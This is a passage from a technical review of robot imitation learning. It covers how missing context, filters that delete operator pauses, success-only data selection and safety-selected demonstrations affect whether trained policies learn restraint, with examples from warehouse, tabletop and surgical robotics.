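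A policy may lose little even when the condition fails. Kumor and colleagues generated 10,000 random worlds for each of four causal structures. In the one structure where their theory rules out guaranteed imitation, the clone's average reward differed from the expert's by a mean of only 0.19% across worlds. The loss of half the reward comes from examples built to be as bad as possible, so a missing variable is not by itself evidence of a large loss. Random worlds are probably a poor guide to restraint, though, because operators tend to stop for things that matter a great deal.

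Most machines also make many decisions in a row, and a later decision can sometimes make up for an earlier one. A robot arm that reaches towards the wrong shelf for lack of a cue can still change course when the label comes into view. Kumor and colleagues give an exact test for whether later actions can correct the outcome in this way. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, study machines that act step by step. They prove that if hidden factors affect both the reward and what happens next, every policy does worse than the expert in at least one world that fits the demonstrations. When the hidden factors affect only one of the two, their methods can sometimes find a policy that is guaranteed to do as well as the expert.

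*RAIL* (2026) provides experimental evidence that missing information causes such failures. Four imitation methods, including behavioural cloning and DAgger, fell short of simulated teachers that could see more than the learners could. When the learners received the teachers' observations in three environments, and complete images instead of masked ones in a fourth, all four methods matched or came close to the teachers.

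### Learning the missing fact by practice

A learner that lacks a fact at the start of a job may be able to work it out along the way. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies jobs in which the hidden context stays fixed throughout. For example, a robot that doesn't know how heavy its load is can find out from how the load moves.

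Their simplest test is a game with five levers, one of which is correct for the whole game. The expert knows which one and nearly always pulls it. After each pull, a light indicates whether the lever was correct, but the light is sometimes wrong. The learner doesn't know the correct lever, but it can remember its pulls and what the light showed after each one.

The history is useful only if the learner interprets its own part in it correctly. For each lever $c$ that might be the correct one, the probability after a series of pulls $a_i$ and signals $o_i$ is proportional to

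$$p(c)\prod_i \pi^E(a_i \mid c)\; p(o_i \mid a_i, c)$$

if the expert made the pulls. The factor $\pi^E(a_i \mid c)$ is the probability that an expert who knows that $c$ is correct would pull lever $a_i$. When the learner made the pulls, that factor should be left out, because the learner did not know the answer. A clone trained only on expert recordings leaves it in.

Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 96% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, and that the light is right 60% of the time. The clone begins by pulling lever 1 at random, and the light signals "wrong". Without the extra factor, the probability that lever 1 is correct falls from 20% to $0.4/(0.4 + 4 \times 0.6)$, or about 14%. With the factor, it rises to $0.384/(0.384 + 4 \times 0.006)$, or about 94%. The clone keeps pulling lever 1 because it treats its own guess as if the expert had made it. This is the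 same copying problem as in the earlier driving experiments, here caused by missing information.

Swamy and colleagues ran the game for 2,000 pulls, with 100 trials for each combination of error rates. The learner that correctly interpreted its own pulls matched the expert whenever the light carried any information. The clone succeeded at some error rates and failed at others only slightly different, and when it failed it was right about one time in five. The clone did better when the expert made more mistakes, because the recordings then included more wrong pulls and their results.

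They also tested simulated animals that had to run at a hidden target speed. Giving a behavioural-cloning policy the last five steps of history made it perform worse on average. DAgger, which lets the learner practise, showed no such sharp decline, and with enough time it predicted the expert's actions better with history than without.

The theoretical guarantee requires that the context shows itself over time and that the learner can recover from early mistakes. Even then it concerns only an average:

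$$\frac{1}{T}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of decisions and $r_t$ is the reward for decision $t$. As $T$ grows without limit, the gap for a learner such as DAgger is at most $\epsilon H$, where $\epsilon$ is the learner's remaining error and $H$ is the most reward that one mistake can lose if an expert takes over afterwards. If the learner pulls the wrong lever, the expert can pull the right one next, so $H$ is small.

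The recovery condition fails when a rare stop is needed to prevent irreversible harm. Once a cart has hit someone, an expert who takes the controls cannot undo it, so the reward lost to the mistake may keep growing with the length of the run. Such events can also be hard to detect in the average reward. Rewards in this theory lie between −1 and 1, so in a run of 10,000 decisions, the reward for a single decision can change the average by at most 0.0002. A learner could therefore almost close the gap and still injure someone once per run.

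The loading bay also fails the other requirement, because the person behind the partition gives no earlier sign that the cart could learn from. In a simulator that penalises collisions, a policy could learn to crawl past every partition. That would be safer than cloning, but it would replace the operator's judgement with a new rule.

### When the hidden context becomes more or less common

When it acts, a machine can sometimes observe context that is missing from the expert's logged data, perhaps because privacy rules kept it out of the recordings or engineers have since added a sensor. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studies this case.

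Suppose a warehouse log contains 1,000 approaches to a storage room, and the operators waited outside in 200 of them. The log doesn't record whether anyone was in the room, but the robot now has a sensor that detects people. If the room was occupied in 20% of the recorded approaches, the operators may have waited whenever someone was inside. If it was occupied in 80% of them, the operators may have waited whenever the room was empty. Without data on how often the room was occupied, a learner can't distinguish between these two rules, and the second would send the robot in only when someone is inside.

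Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the context affects which actions are good but not how the world responds to them. The proof assumes a learner without an engineer's background knowledge. An engineer would guess correctly that the operators waited for people, but guessing would be much harder if the context were a maintenance code or a coloured tag.

Their result is more favourable when the context changes how the machine moves but not what counts as success. A wet floor, for instance, affects how a robot should brake but not its goal. A policy that reproduces the expert's overall mix of situations and actions then does as well as the expert, if the log covers every context the robot will meet. A learner that also receives rewards as it practises can correct for the changed frequencies whether or not the context affects what counts as success.

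The log may also contain an unreliable measure of the hidden factor. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) gives the example of a driver who brakes according to how slippery they think the road is. The car records wheel slip, an imperfect measure of grip. A clone that relies on wheel slip can work well until it moves to a vehicle with different sensors.

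They propose a policy that depends less on the faulty measurement. In each recorded state, it takes the action the expert would choose most often across all the hidden conditions. This makes sense for steering on roads of varying grip, but it would remove rare restraint completely, as in the loading-bay clone that always picked the most likely action.

### Disturbances that the operator did not know about

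Operators don't know everything that shapes a recording either. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates hidden factors the expert took into account from hidden noise the expert could not see. In its airline pricing example, the staff who set profit margins know about seasons and upcoming events, which the data omits. When they set the margin, they don't know the fluctuating operating costs that also change the final price.

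In teleoperation, the sound of footsteps would belong with the seasonal knowledge, and a gust of wind that pushes a drone sideways would belong with the operating costs. Shao and colleagues write the recorded action as

$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u_t^{o}) + u_t^{\varepsilon}$$

where $s_t$ is the recorded state, $u_t^{o}$ is what only the expert knew and $u_t^{\varepsilon}$ is the noise. A policy should try to infer $u_t^{o}$ from the history and ignore $u_t^{\varepsilon}$. Plain cloning does not separate them. If gusts last several seconds, earlier movements help to predict the present gust, and the clone learns to reproduce the push as if the pilot had intended it.

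Their method uses only history old enough to be unrelated to the present noise. It assumes that the noise is added to the intended action and stops having any influence after a known number of steps. Under those assumptions, the method removes the noise, but it recovers the expert's private knowledge only as far as that knowledge can be inferred from the history. Where it can't be, the policy averages over the possibilities, as when the cart slows slightly at every approach.

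### What operators see and feel

Three recent studies changed what operators could see or feel, then trained policies on the operators' demonstrations. None measured restraint directly, but they show how a difference between what the operator senses and what the policy receives as input affects the trained policy.

*What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues, 2026) varied how a robot was displayed to the people operating it. Participants controlled a simulated five-fingered hand and had to place a mug in a box. One group of six novices saw the hand's real shape. Two other groups of six novices saw 11 points at its joints and fingertips. One of these groups saw all the points highlighted, and the other saw only those on the thumb and index finger highlighted. Four experts, one of whom co-wrote the paper, saw the real shape. Each participant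 made 100 attempts, for a total of 2,200.

The researchers trained two types of policy on the successful attempts, using 100 demonstrations at a time. One received the robot's joint readings and a cloud of 512 points representing the whole scene. The other received the same 11 hand points that some of the operators had seen, plus two points on the mug. Each policy success rate below is the share of 300 simulated runs that succeeded within 400 time steps (20 seconds).

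| What the demonstrators saw | Successful attempts while recording | Policy given the scene | Policy given the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hand (novices) | 320 of 600 | 47.7% | 56.3% |
| All points highlighted (novices) | 352 of 600 | 54.0% | 53.7% |
| Thumb and index finger highlighted (novices) | 441 of 600 | 46.3% | 57.3% |
| Real hand (experts) | 360 of 400 | 62.0% | 70.0% |

Among the novice groups, the thumb-and-index group's demonstrations produced the worst policy when the policy received the scene and the best when it received the points. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that engineers should choose the operator's display and the policy's input together. The evidence is only suggestive, because the lead in the last column is a single percentage point, the groups were small, and the two policies also had different network designs. The group with all the points highlighted gained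 nothing when the policy's input switched from the scene to the points, so seeing the same points as the policy was not enough in itself.

The task also gave operators little time to be cautious. Attempts that ran past 18.8 seconds counted as failures, and the policies trained only on successes, so the training data would have excluded any attempt in which the operator waited too long.

In *The Missing Touch*, Kota, Reardon and Colgate (2026) varied what operators could feel. The robot had one finger with a touch sensor. A pad of 32 tiny inflatable domes reproduced the pattern of contact on the operator's fingertip. Operators always felt the overall force through the controls, but the pad was either off, inflated as a whole, inflated in two halves or set to reproduce the full pattern. Twelve people used the robot to press one of two buttons a centimetre apart, and another ten rolled a peg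 forwards and back. None of them could see the workspace. Each person completed 48 trials, 12 with each pad setting.

The detailed touch pattern cut the average time by 46% for the buttons and 33% for the peg, compared with no pattern. Operators also overshot the buttons less and slipped off the peg less often. Kota and colleagues then trained two policies on peg-rolling demonstrations, one on those recorded with the pad off and the other on those recorded with full detail. The policy trained with full detail succeeded in 12 of 13 attempts, and the other in 12 of 19. Chance may account for part of this difference because there were few attempts. The successful runs of the full-detail policy were also 29% faster on average.

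Both policies received images from the touch sensor and a camera. With the pad off, the log contained more than the operator knew, the reverse of the horn example. The extra information did not make up for demonstrations by people who were groping for the peg. Operators can hold back only in response to something they perceive, so a cue that only the log records won't produce any restraint to copy. Kota and colleagues note a similar effect in people with numbed fingertips, who grip objects much harder than necessary.

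The third study gave operators force information that the policies did not receive. *ACE-F* (Yan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that pushes back against the operator's hand when the robot meets resistance. It estimates the force from the distance between where the operator told the robot to go and where it went. The team collected 50 simulated demonstrations per task, with and without this feedback, and trained policies on only two camera views and the joint positions.

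Policies trained on demonstrations with force feedback did better on all three tasks than those trained without it, even though the feedback let operators act on something missing from the policy's input, which by the reasoning of the horn example could have done harm. Their success rates were 95% versus 60% at lifting a block, 52.6% versus 30% at stacking, and 75% versus 65% at wiping a table. In the wiping task, operators without feedback sometimes pressed so hard that the arm reached a joint limit. Those who could feel the table pressed more gently, and the recorded positions apparently captured enough of that gentleness for a policy to learn it. Yan and colleagues do not report how many people recorded the demonstrations, so differences between operators may explain some of the results.

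Two of their other tests come closer to testing restraint, although they trained no policies on the data. In one, people dragged a simulated block towards an invisible obstacle and had to stop on reaching it. With force feedback, they stopped in time in 94.4% of trials, even when the lights went out halfway. With a differently designed controller that had no force feedback, they stopped in time in 75% of trials with the lights on. The force feedback let operators feel a contact that the cameras could not record. A policy trained on those images would have to infer the contact from a small change in the block's movement.

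In the other test, people stacked cans from heaviest to lightest and could weigh them on a scale. Those without force feedback used the scale twice per trial on average, while those with force feedback never used it because they could feel the weight. The better controller thus removed a visible step from which a policy might have learned that weight determined the order.

But a log can also contain evidence of an object's weight without a force sensor. *Mind the Gap* (2026) includes a task in which a robot sorts identical-looking objects of 50 and 350 grams. The policy receives camera images and a record of both the commanded and the actual movement. A heavy object makes the arm fall further short of its command, so the difference between the two is evidence of the weight. That evidence would have been much weaker if the researchers had saved only the actual positions.

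### Does a shared camera feed solve the problem?

Operators who see only what the machine's cameras see may seem unable to act on anything missing from the log. Yamaguchi and colleagues mention one such system, Open-TeleVision, which streams the policy's camera images to the operator. Driving researchers have also tried restricting a simulated teacher to what the learner can see.

The argument has a sound basis in theory, since cloning works when the learner sees everything on which the expert based the action. A shared feed removes many differences at once, including glances around the room and sounds from behind a partition, but it does so by giving the operator less information. At the loading bay, an operator with only the video would not hear the person behind the partition and would drive on like the clone. The log would then contain no hidden context, and the policy could copy the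 operator perfectly, but neither would stop for the person. It would be better to add a microphone that both the operator and the policy can use.

A person and a policy can also receive different information from "the same feed". In the mug experiment, the camera for the operator's display and the depth camera for the policy had the same position, but the operator saw a picture of the scene while one of the policies received 512 points. Engineers also often shrink images or keep only the last few frames to reduce the computation needed for training, and a hairline crack or a distant face may be lost.

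Even when operators and the policy see the same images, operators bring knowledge from outside the session. In the AgiBot experiment, limiting operators to the robot's view did not help when they already knew where the hidden block was. Similarly, if a supervisor says in the morning that a pipe is under pressure, the operator may go around it all day, but the video shows only an ordinary pipe. Engineers could add the briefing to the policy's task description if someone writes it down.

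An operator may also act on memory, such as by avoiding a shelf because it wobbled an hour ago. The wobble may well be in the log, but it is hidden from a policy that receives only the last few seconds. A longer history could include it, but might also cause the copying problems that long histories have caused before.

Operator training is the weakest of these objections. Suppose every operator has learned that a bulging battery is dangerous and backs away from one. The log records the bulge and the retreat, though not the knowledge that connects them. Because that knowledge applies every time, a policy can learn the connection from enough examples without knowing any chemistry. Training becomes hidden context only when it varies, for example when half the operators have taken the battery course and the log doesn't record who was at the controls.

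The same reasoning applies to accountability. If all operators are equally afraid of causing an injury, their caution is part of the rule that the policy copies. Problems arise when the stakes during recording differ from those in use. The novices in the mug experiment received 2,000 yen (about 14 dollars) for a session and lost nothing if they dropped a mug in the simulator. The same people might have moved more slowly around a real patient, but a policy can't learn how much more slowly from the simulated session.

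Bo and Ghassami explicitly allow the unrecorded part of a situation to include the expert's beliefs and internal context, but they tested their method on partly simulated hospital data, not on operators who had been briefed differently. The three interface studies varied what operators saw and felt, but not what they had been told or what they would be held responsible for. An experiment could isolate the effect of what operators have been told by giving two groups the same video and controls, warning only one group about a hazard, and comparing the policies trained on each group's recordings.

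## Robot-arm datasets that delete the pauses

Many robot-arm recordings contain the reason for a pause, unlike the loading-bay log, which left out what the operator heard. The cameras film a person's hand in the way, and the joint readings show the arm standing still until the hand has gone. A policy could learn from such a recording when to wait, unless engineers have told the operators not to pause or have cut the pauses out afterwards.

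### Instructions to keep moving

BusyBox is a 3D-printed box with buttons, switches, sliders, a knob and pluggable wires. Microsoft researchers designed it to test whether robots can use familiar controls in unfamiliar arrangements. *Benchmarking Affordance Generalization with BusyBox* (Fortier, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,993 demonstrations on a two-armed robot and lists the instructions given to the operators.

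Operators had up to 45 seconds to insert a wire and up to 20 seconds for any other task. One instruction was "Keep moving", and they could hold still only when "something dynamic is happening", such as a wire dropping. They ended the recording as soon as the task was complete. These rules were meant to avoid bias and unpredictable behaviour in the trained models.

The exception would probably cover a hand passing through the workspace, because a hand moves, but it would not cover an operator who stops to look at a frayed wire or to work out whether the knob has jammed. The operators also never faced a task where the right choice was to do nothing. Before each demonstration, a script chose a random arrangement of the box but excluded any in which the goal was already met, so the knob never started at 4 if the instruction was to turn it to 4.

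These rules make sense for a harmless box in a laboratory, but they matter more if someone reuses the demonstrations for another purpose. Fortier and colleagues took the idea for BusyBox from *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, a game in which two players must talk to each other to defuse a bomb, and suggest using it to study how people and robots work together. A robot playing that game would sometimes have to wait for its partner to finish speaking, and these demonstrations give it little chance to learn to do that.

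### How a pause filter works

Operators pause even when told not to, and engineers can remove those pauses with a filter. Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *SCAP*, describe one in detail. SCAP itself is a training method that hides random parts of the images and instructions, so that a policy learns to use both. To test it on a real arm, Lin and colleagues recorded 300 demonstrations of placing roofs on toy houses, at 30 frames a second. The arm had seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. Their filter works as follows:

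1. Compare each frame with the next. The step between them is idle if every joint turned by less than 10⁻⁴ radians and the gripper's opening changed by less than 10⁻⁴ metres.
2. Keep the frame at which each active step begins, and the last frame that the arm moved to. Delete all the others, along with their camera images.
3. Compare the frames that are now neighbours, and repeat until no idle steps remain.
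4. Give each remaining frame a new action label, which is the position of the joints and gripper in the next remaining frame.
5. Check that the gripper opens and closes as many times as before, and that the cuts have not created sudden jumps in position.

Suppose the remaining frames were originally numbered $r_0, r_1, \ldots$, and $x[i]$ is the measured position in frame $i$. The policy learns to go from $x[r_k]$ to $x[r_{k+1}]$, however much time originally passed between them.

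A joint counts as idle only if it turns more slowly than about 0.17 degrees a second, which is about 2.4 millimetres a second at the end of an arm reaching 80 centimetres from that joint. A complete stop falls below this threshold, but an operator who merely slows down will usually stay above it, and so may one whose trembling hand keeps the arm moving slightly.

The filter sets no minimum length for a pause, so it removes a stop of a thirtieth of a second as well as a stop of a minute. It also makes no exception for pauses around the gripper's opening and closing, when an operator may wait to see whether an object is secure. Lin and colleagues keep the original timestamps, which would let an engineer find every cut later, but the exported video runs at a steady 30 frames a second. They caution that their checks for jumps do not justify removing waits during contact when the robot is in use.

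### A deliberate wait in ten frames

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup towards a tray by turning a single joint, and the log has two frames a second. A person reaches across the tray. The operator takes half a second to react, waits until the hand is gone, and continues.

| Frame | Joint angle (radians) | Hand in view | Operator's action | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | no | move to 0.20 | kept |
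| 1 | 0.20 | yes | move to 0.30 | kept |
| 2 | 0.30 | yes | stay at 0.30 | deleted |
| 3 | 0.30 | yes | stay at 0.30 | deleted |
| 4 | 0.30 | yes | stay at 0.30 | deleted |
| 5 | 0.30 | yes | stay at 0.30 | deleted |
| 6 | 0.30 | no | move to 0.40 | kept |
| 7 | 0.40 | no | move to 0.50 | kept |
| 8 | 0.50 | no | move to 0.60 | kept |
| 9 | 0.60 | no | (end of recording) | kept |

In the filtered recording, the arm moves smoothly by 0.10 radians per frame. The recording passes the check for jumps because the arm's position in frame 6 is exactly where it was heading in frame 1.

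In the original recording, the hand is in view in five frames, and the operator stays still in four of them. A policy trained on many such recordings would learn to stay still 80% of the time when it sees a hand. After filtering, the only remaining frame that shows the hand is from before the operator reacted, and its action is to keep moving. A thousand demonstrations filtered this way would contain a thousand examples of moving with a hand in view and none of waiting.

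Other forms of restraint remain in the data. If the operator had pulled the arm back instead of stopping, as in the HABIT demonstrations with a human partner, the retreat would have counted as movement and been kept.

### Other ways to screen out stillness

*Physical Words* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies a different kind of filter to a much larger collection, about 7,000 hours of recordings of robots and human hands. The filter checks for frozen motion, too many stationary steps and unusually long recordings. Its thresholds start at the 1st and 99th percentiles among comparable recordings and are then adjusted by hand. Such a check can exclude a whole recording, so a long wait might also remove the movements before and after it from the training data.

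The labels in this project also include no verb that means "wait" or "hold". Before it moves, the policy predicts a verb for the next stage of the task from a set of 16, including "approach", "pick", "push" and "insert". A language model assigned the verbs to the recordings and agreed with human annotators on 95% of a sample of 500. Its errors often came from ambiguous or incidental movements, such as fingers tapping on a table during a pause, which it could label as "click". The policy can still output commands that keep the robot in place, but it cannot first predict that waiting comes next.

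*Practice Makes Policies* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes idle frames from data that a robot collected through its own trials, with no human operator. When the trained policy runs, the controlling program ends the run if the joints have hardly moved over the last eight batches of commands, then checks whether the task is complete. If the policy had stopped for a person, the program could treat the wait as the end of an attempt and, after repeated failures, switch to another way of doing the task.

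### Why engineers remove pauses

Policies trained on pauses often freeze, for much the same reason that the simulated cars stayed still after stopping. Cowling's desktop arm usually failed to start until the idle openings were cut from its demonstrations. Suppose an operator spends one second lining up the gripper before each grasp, in a log with 50 frames a second. If the images during that second look alike, 49 frames have "stay" as their action and one has "move", so a policy that picks the most likely action will never move. The operator moved because they had finished checking the alignment, but the images don't show when that happened.

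*Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (Chen, Brakel and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem on nine simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting fruit in a bowl or a glass on a rack. People using a virtual-reality headset gave between 214 and 616 demonstrations of each task. Policies trained on the unfiltered demonstrations idled in 84.9% of their failed runs, compared with 22.3% for a diffusion policy.

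Chen and colleagues observed that operators tended to pause just before difficult manoeuvres, such as grasping or inserting an object, and that the policies got stuck in the same places. They illustrated this with individual runs but did not count how often it happens. If this is typical, a pause filter removes frames mainly from the parts of a task that need the most care.

Chen and colleagues repeatedly sampled the policy's next action and found that the variance in idle states was about a sixth of what it was elsewhere. The policy kept predicting the same tiny movement instead of switching between several options. It did this whether or not there was any reason to wait, so the idling was not caution.

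For comparison, they trained policies on data without the smallest movements and had these policies carry out 40 steps at a time, instead of 20, before taking in new images. Only 3.5% of failed runs then contained idling, but success rates often fell, even after extensive tuning. They suspect that the small movements were needed for precision. Because they changed two things at once, the comparison can't separate the effect of the filter from that of the longer sequences. The longer sequences themselves reduce restraint, since the arm moved for 0.8 seconds without new images, up from 0.4.

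### Nudging a stalled arm

Chen and colleagues' alternative is to leave the pauses in the data and intervene when the policy stalls. A program watches the joints, and when they have barely moved for a set time, it replaces the policy's command with

$$a = \sigma s_t + (1-\sigma)s_0$$

where $s_t$ is the present position of the joints, $s_0$ is their position at the start of the run, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the nudge. In the main experiments $\sigma$ was 0.6, so the command was to go 40% of the way back to the start. The policy then takes over again from a slightly different position, where it may predict something more useful.

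Chen and colleagues report a gain of 5 to 10 percentage points in simulation, although the average over all nine tasks was 4.4. The fruit-bowl task gained almost 10 points, while insertion tasks gained less. On a real robot with a three-fingered hand, the method raised success at inserting a connector by 15 to 35 points, or three to seven more successes in 20 trials. That result is not evidence about pauses copied from people, because the real robot's policy learned from a million pause-free simulated runs by another program. It stalled because the real world differed from the simulation.

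The nudge keeps the small, precise movements that a filter would delete, but it would move the arm even if the policy had rightly stopped for a person. Moving back towards the start is safer than pushing forward, but the policy then tries again whether or not the person has left. Chen and colleagues also use stalled runs for further training. When a run fails, they lower the probability of the actions that led to the stall. If the run failed only because a person stayed in the way until time ran out, this training would make the policy less likely to stop next time.

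They suggest two other uses for detected stalls that would fit better with restraint: engineers could record new demonstrations for the situations where the policy stalls, or have a person step in there. The BusyBox team similarly recorded several hundred extra demonstrations that began in poses where earlier policies had got stuck. These helped especially with pulling wires and turning the knob. Such demonstrations reduce freezing by showing the policy how to continue, without deleting pauses that people made for a reason.

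### Keeping only the successes

Engineers who keep only successful recordings can lose examples of restraint even if they leave every pause in, because they count a task the operator declined or abandoned as a failure.

Suppose operators pour drinks 200 times with a remotely controlled arm, and 12 of the glasses are cracked. The operators notice the crack in 10 cases and put the bottle down. In the other two, they miss it and pour, and the glass happens to hold. If engineers keep only the successful recordings, they delete all 10 refusals, and the policy trains on just two recordings with cracked glasses, both showing a successful pour.

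Unsuccessful recordings can be useful for training. Song, Mittal and Jain (2026), in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, studied three tasks that operators almost always failed: carrying a plate of tomatoes with two arms, passing a marker from one gripper to the other and standing it upright, and pouring wine. A language model wrote a program that limited the operators' commands, for example by keeping the two arms at nearly the same height. With the program running, operators succeeded in 70% to 90% of attempts. The researchers then trained some policies on the successes alone and others on all attempts, and tested each policy ten times per task with the program still running.

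| Task | Trained on successes only | Trained on all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato plate | 60% | 70% |
| Marker | 50% | 60% |
| Wine | 40% | 60% |

The differences were one or two trials per task, and the datasets that included all attempts were larger. With the limiting program off, the extra recordings helped only on the marker task. The failures were spills and toppled markers rather than refusals, so the experiment does not show that a policy can learn from an operator who refuses.

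The marker task contains a pause that matters. In one round, operators got the marker upright in nine of ten attempts and then knocked it over while letting go. The revised program held the arm still while the fingers opened, and a later version delayed the opening and kept the arm from retreating until the gripper was open. Operators succeeded in nine of ten attempts with the final version, compared with one of ten without the program. A filter like SCAP's would keep the frames in which the fingers move but could delete the moments of complete stillness before and after.

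The policies learned only part of this restraint from the recordings, even though the recorded commands had already passed through the limiting program. When Song, Mittal and Jain switched the program off during testing, the success rate of the policies trained on all attempts fell from 70% to 0% with the tomatoes and from 60% to 40% on each of the other tasks.

### Do safe demonstrations produce safe policies?

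Engineers can also select demonstrations for safety. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for 200 simulated household tasks and checked whether the trained policies followed the safety rules. Some rules require a simple form of waiting, such as keeping a container on the table until its lid is on, or a jar until it is closed. Other rules forbid knocking things over, spilling liquid or touching food.

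A program checks every step of a run against the rules for that task. The researchers used it to select 8,000 demonstrations, 40 per task, that completed the task without breaking a rule. An automated planner produced these demonstrations, so the experiment concerns the value of safe examples in general, not human restraint.

The team fine-tuned (further trained) four pretrained policies, π0, π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and SmolVLA, on these demonstrations. They then tested each policy three times on each of 1,000 scenarios. These covered every task in its standard form and in four variants, with a different object colour, wording, object position or room.

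The fine-tuned policies safely completed between 7.5% and 29.8% of the tasks in their standard form. The team could also test three of the policies before fine-tuning, and those had completed almost none safely. But even after fine-tuning, 6% to 21% of successful runs broke a safety rule, depending on the policy, and not all of the overall violation rates improved.

| Policy | Runs with a violation, before fine-tuning | Runs with a violation, after fine-tuning | Violations among runs that touched a relevant object, after fine-tuning |
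|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 22.3% | 17.5% | 20.9% |
| π0 | 16.7% | 23.8% | about 25% |
| SmolVLA | 16.8% | 37.3% | 42.1% |

The low violation rates before fine-tuning are misleading, because in between half and four-fifths of the apparently safe runs the robot never touched anything relevant. Fine-tuning made the policies act more often, which gave them more chances to break a rule. Among runs in which the robot did touch something relevant, violations became less common for all three policies, falling from 54% to 21% for π0.5.

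The lid task comes closest to a test of waiting. In every demonstration, the planner put the lid on before lifting the container. Fine-tuned on these demonstrations, π0 completed the standard version in 11 of 90 runs and broke the safety rules in 9 of those 11. Its successor π0.5, fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, completed 10 and broke the rules in only one of them. Few runs were completed, but whether a policy learns to wait seems to depend on the policy as well as the data.

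More demonstrations of the same kind did not reliably help. Peng and colleagues trained π0.5 to put objects in a cabinet using 8, 20, 32 or 40 demonstrations per task, and the share of safe completions stayed close to zero. They suggest that policies may need examples of near-failures and recoveries, which tend to be excluded when demonstrations are selected for clean success. Stating the safety rule in the instruction had mixed effects. Among runs in which π0.5 touched a relevant object, the share without violations rose from 61% to 74% on the jar tasks but fell from 70% to 62% on tasks with stacked objects.

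The simulation also did not reliably predict how often a real robot would break the rules. When the team repeated some of the tasks on a physical arm, simulated and real success rates were strongly correlated (0.91), but violation rates were not (0.09).

### The missing measurement

None of these studies measured how pause filtering affects safety. Chen and colleagues measured how filtering combined with longer runs between images affected idling and success. Lin and colleagues trained every version of their policy on the same filtered demonstrations, so their results can't show what the filter changed. Peng and colleagues counted safety violations but did not vary the pauses. The ten-frame example shows how a filter can turn a recorded wait into an instruction to proceed, but we can still only infer how often this makes a robot less safe.

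The effect may be small in many laboratories. If nobody enters the workspace during recording, the filter probably removes mostly lag, reaction time and lining up. It also keeps retreats and slow approaches. A separate safety system may stop the arm too, but only for hazards it can detect. For instance, the limiting program in the marker task used only the robot's position readings while it ran, so it could not have detected a hand.

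A direct test would need recordings in which operators sometimes wait for a visible reason. Engineers could train the same policy twice, once on the full recordings and once on a copy with the pauses removed, then run both versions with and without that reason present. They would have to count how often the robot failed to wait and how often it failed to start again, because a policy that never moved would score best if they counted only collisions.

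## Surgery: who decides that it is time to cut

On most surgical robots, a surgeon at a console moves two hand controls, and instruments inside the patient follow. The robot can log those movements and the video from the endoscope, a camera inside the body. Researchers have begun to train policies on such recordings. A policy that copies a surgeon's movements without the surgeon's restraint could cut the wrong duct and do lasting harm.

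In practice, surgeons still make almost all the decisions. The review *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* cites a count of 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between 2015 and 2023. Of these, 86% only assist a surgeon. The review found no robot in clinical use at either of the two highest levels of autonomy.

### How surgeons slow down

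Experienced surgeons do much of a routine operation almost automatically. Moulton, Regehr and colleagues (2010), in *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room*, studied the moments when they stop doing so. The researchers interviewed 28 surgeons for an hour each and watched five liver, pancreas and bile duct surgeons during 29 operations, or 147 hours. Surgeons switched to more effortful work in four ways. The most extreme was "stopping", or halting the operation. The most subtle was "fine-tuning", or attending to some minor event while carrying on. Failing to switch when needed, which the researchers call "drifting", led to errors and near misses.

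*‘Slowing Down When You Should’* (2010), by the same group, examines what triggers these moments. Surgeons plan some of them before the operation, because a step is always delicate (tying off the vessels at the top of the thyroid, for example) or because a scan showed something abnormal. Others are responses to surprises, such as a tumour that sticks to surrounding tissue.

A log would capture these moments unevenly. When a surgeon stops, the instruments stand still, and a filter that removes pauses could delete the stop. Fine-tuning might not change the instruments' movements at all. Colleagues often notice it from other signs. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, one surgeon said he might sweat a little or look less happy. Some important decisions may involve no pause. *Surgeons' intraoperative decision making and risk management* found that surgeons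 made the key decision of an operation quickly and intuitively in 46% of cases, and by comparing alternatives in 50%.

Surgeons can also change the operation. If inflammation hides the ducts around a gallbladder, they may switch from small incisions to open surgery, or remove only part of the gallbladder. *The second "time-out"* proposes a scheduled pause in long robotic operations, partly so that the surgeon can reconsider the approach or ask a colleague. It argues that surgeons seated comfortably at a console, away from the patient, may lose track of time. When a surgeon switches to open surgery, the robot's recording ends early, and engineers who keep only completed operations would discard it. A less extensive operation may produce a complete recording, but the recording doesn't show why the surgeon chose to do less.

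Surgeons' restraint is also unreliable. *Decision Fatigue in the Attending Surgeon* describes how tired surgeons can miss an early sign of a complication or wrongly judge that tissue is healthy enough for them to proceed. A policy trained on their logs could also learn to repeat those lapses.

### What a surgical log leaves out

*Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest open collection of medical robot data, with 780 hours of recordings from 119 datasets. Of those hours, 499 are from operations on patients. Every dataset pairs video with the instruments' movements. Five also track where the operator was looking, and one, an ultrasound dataset, includes force. The listed sensors do not include a microphone. Most of the recordings show successful work.

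Nearly all of these logs therefore lack a direct measurement of the tissue's resistance, though they may show some of it indirectly. Cameras record the tissue stretching, and some robots log both commanded and actual joint positions. The difference between those positions revealed an object's weight in the sorting task, but it is probably noisier on surgical robots because the cables that drive their instruments stretch and wear differently on each machine.

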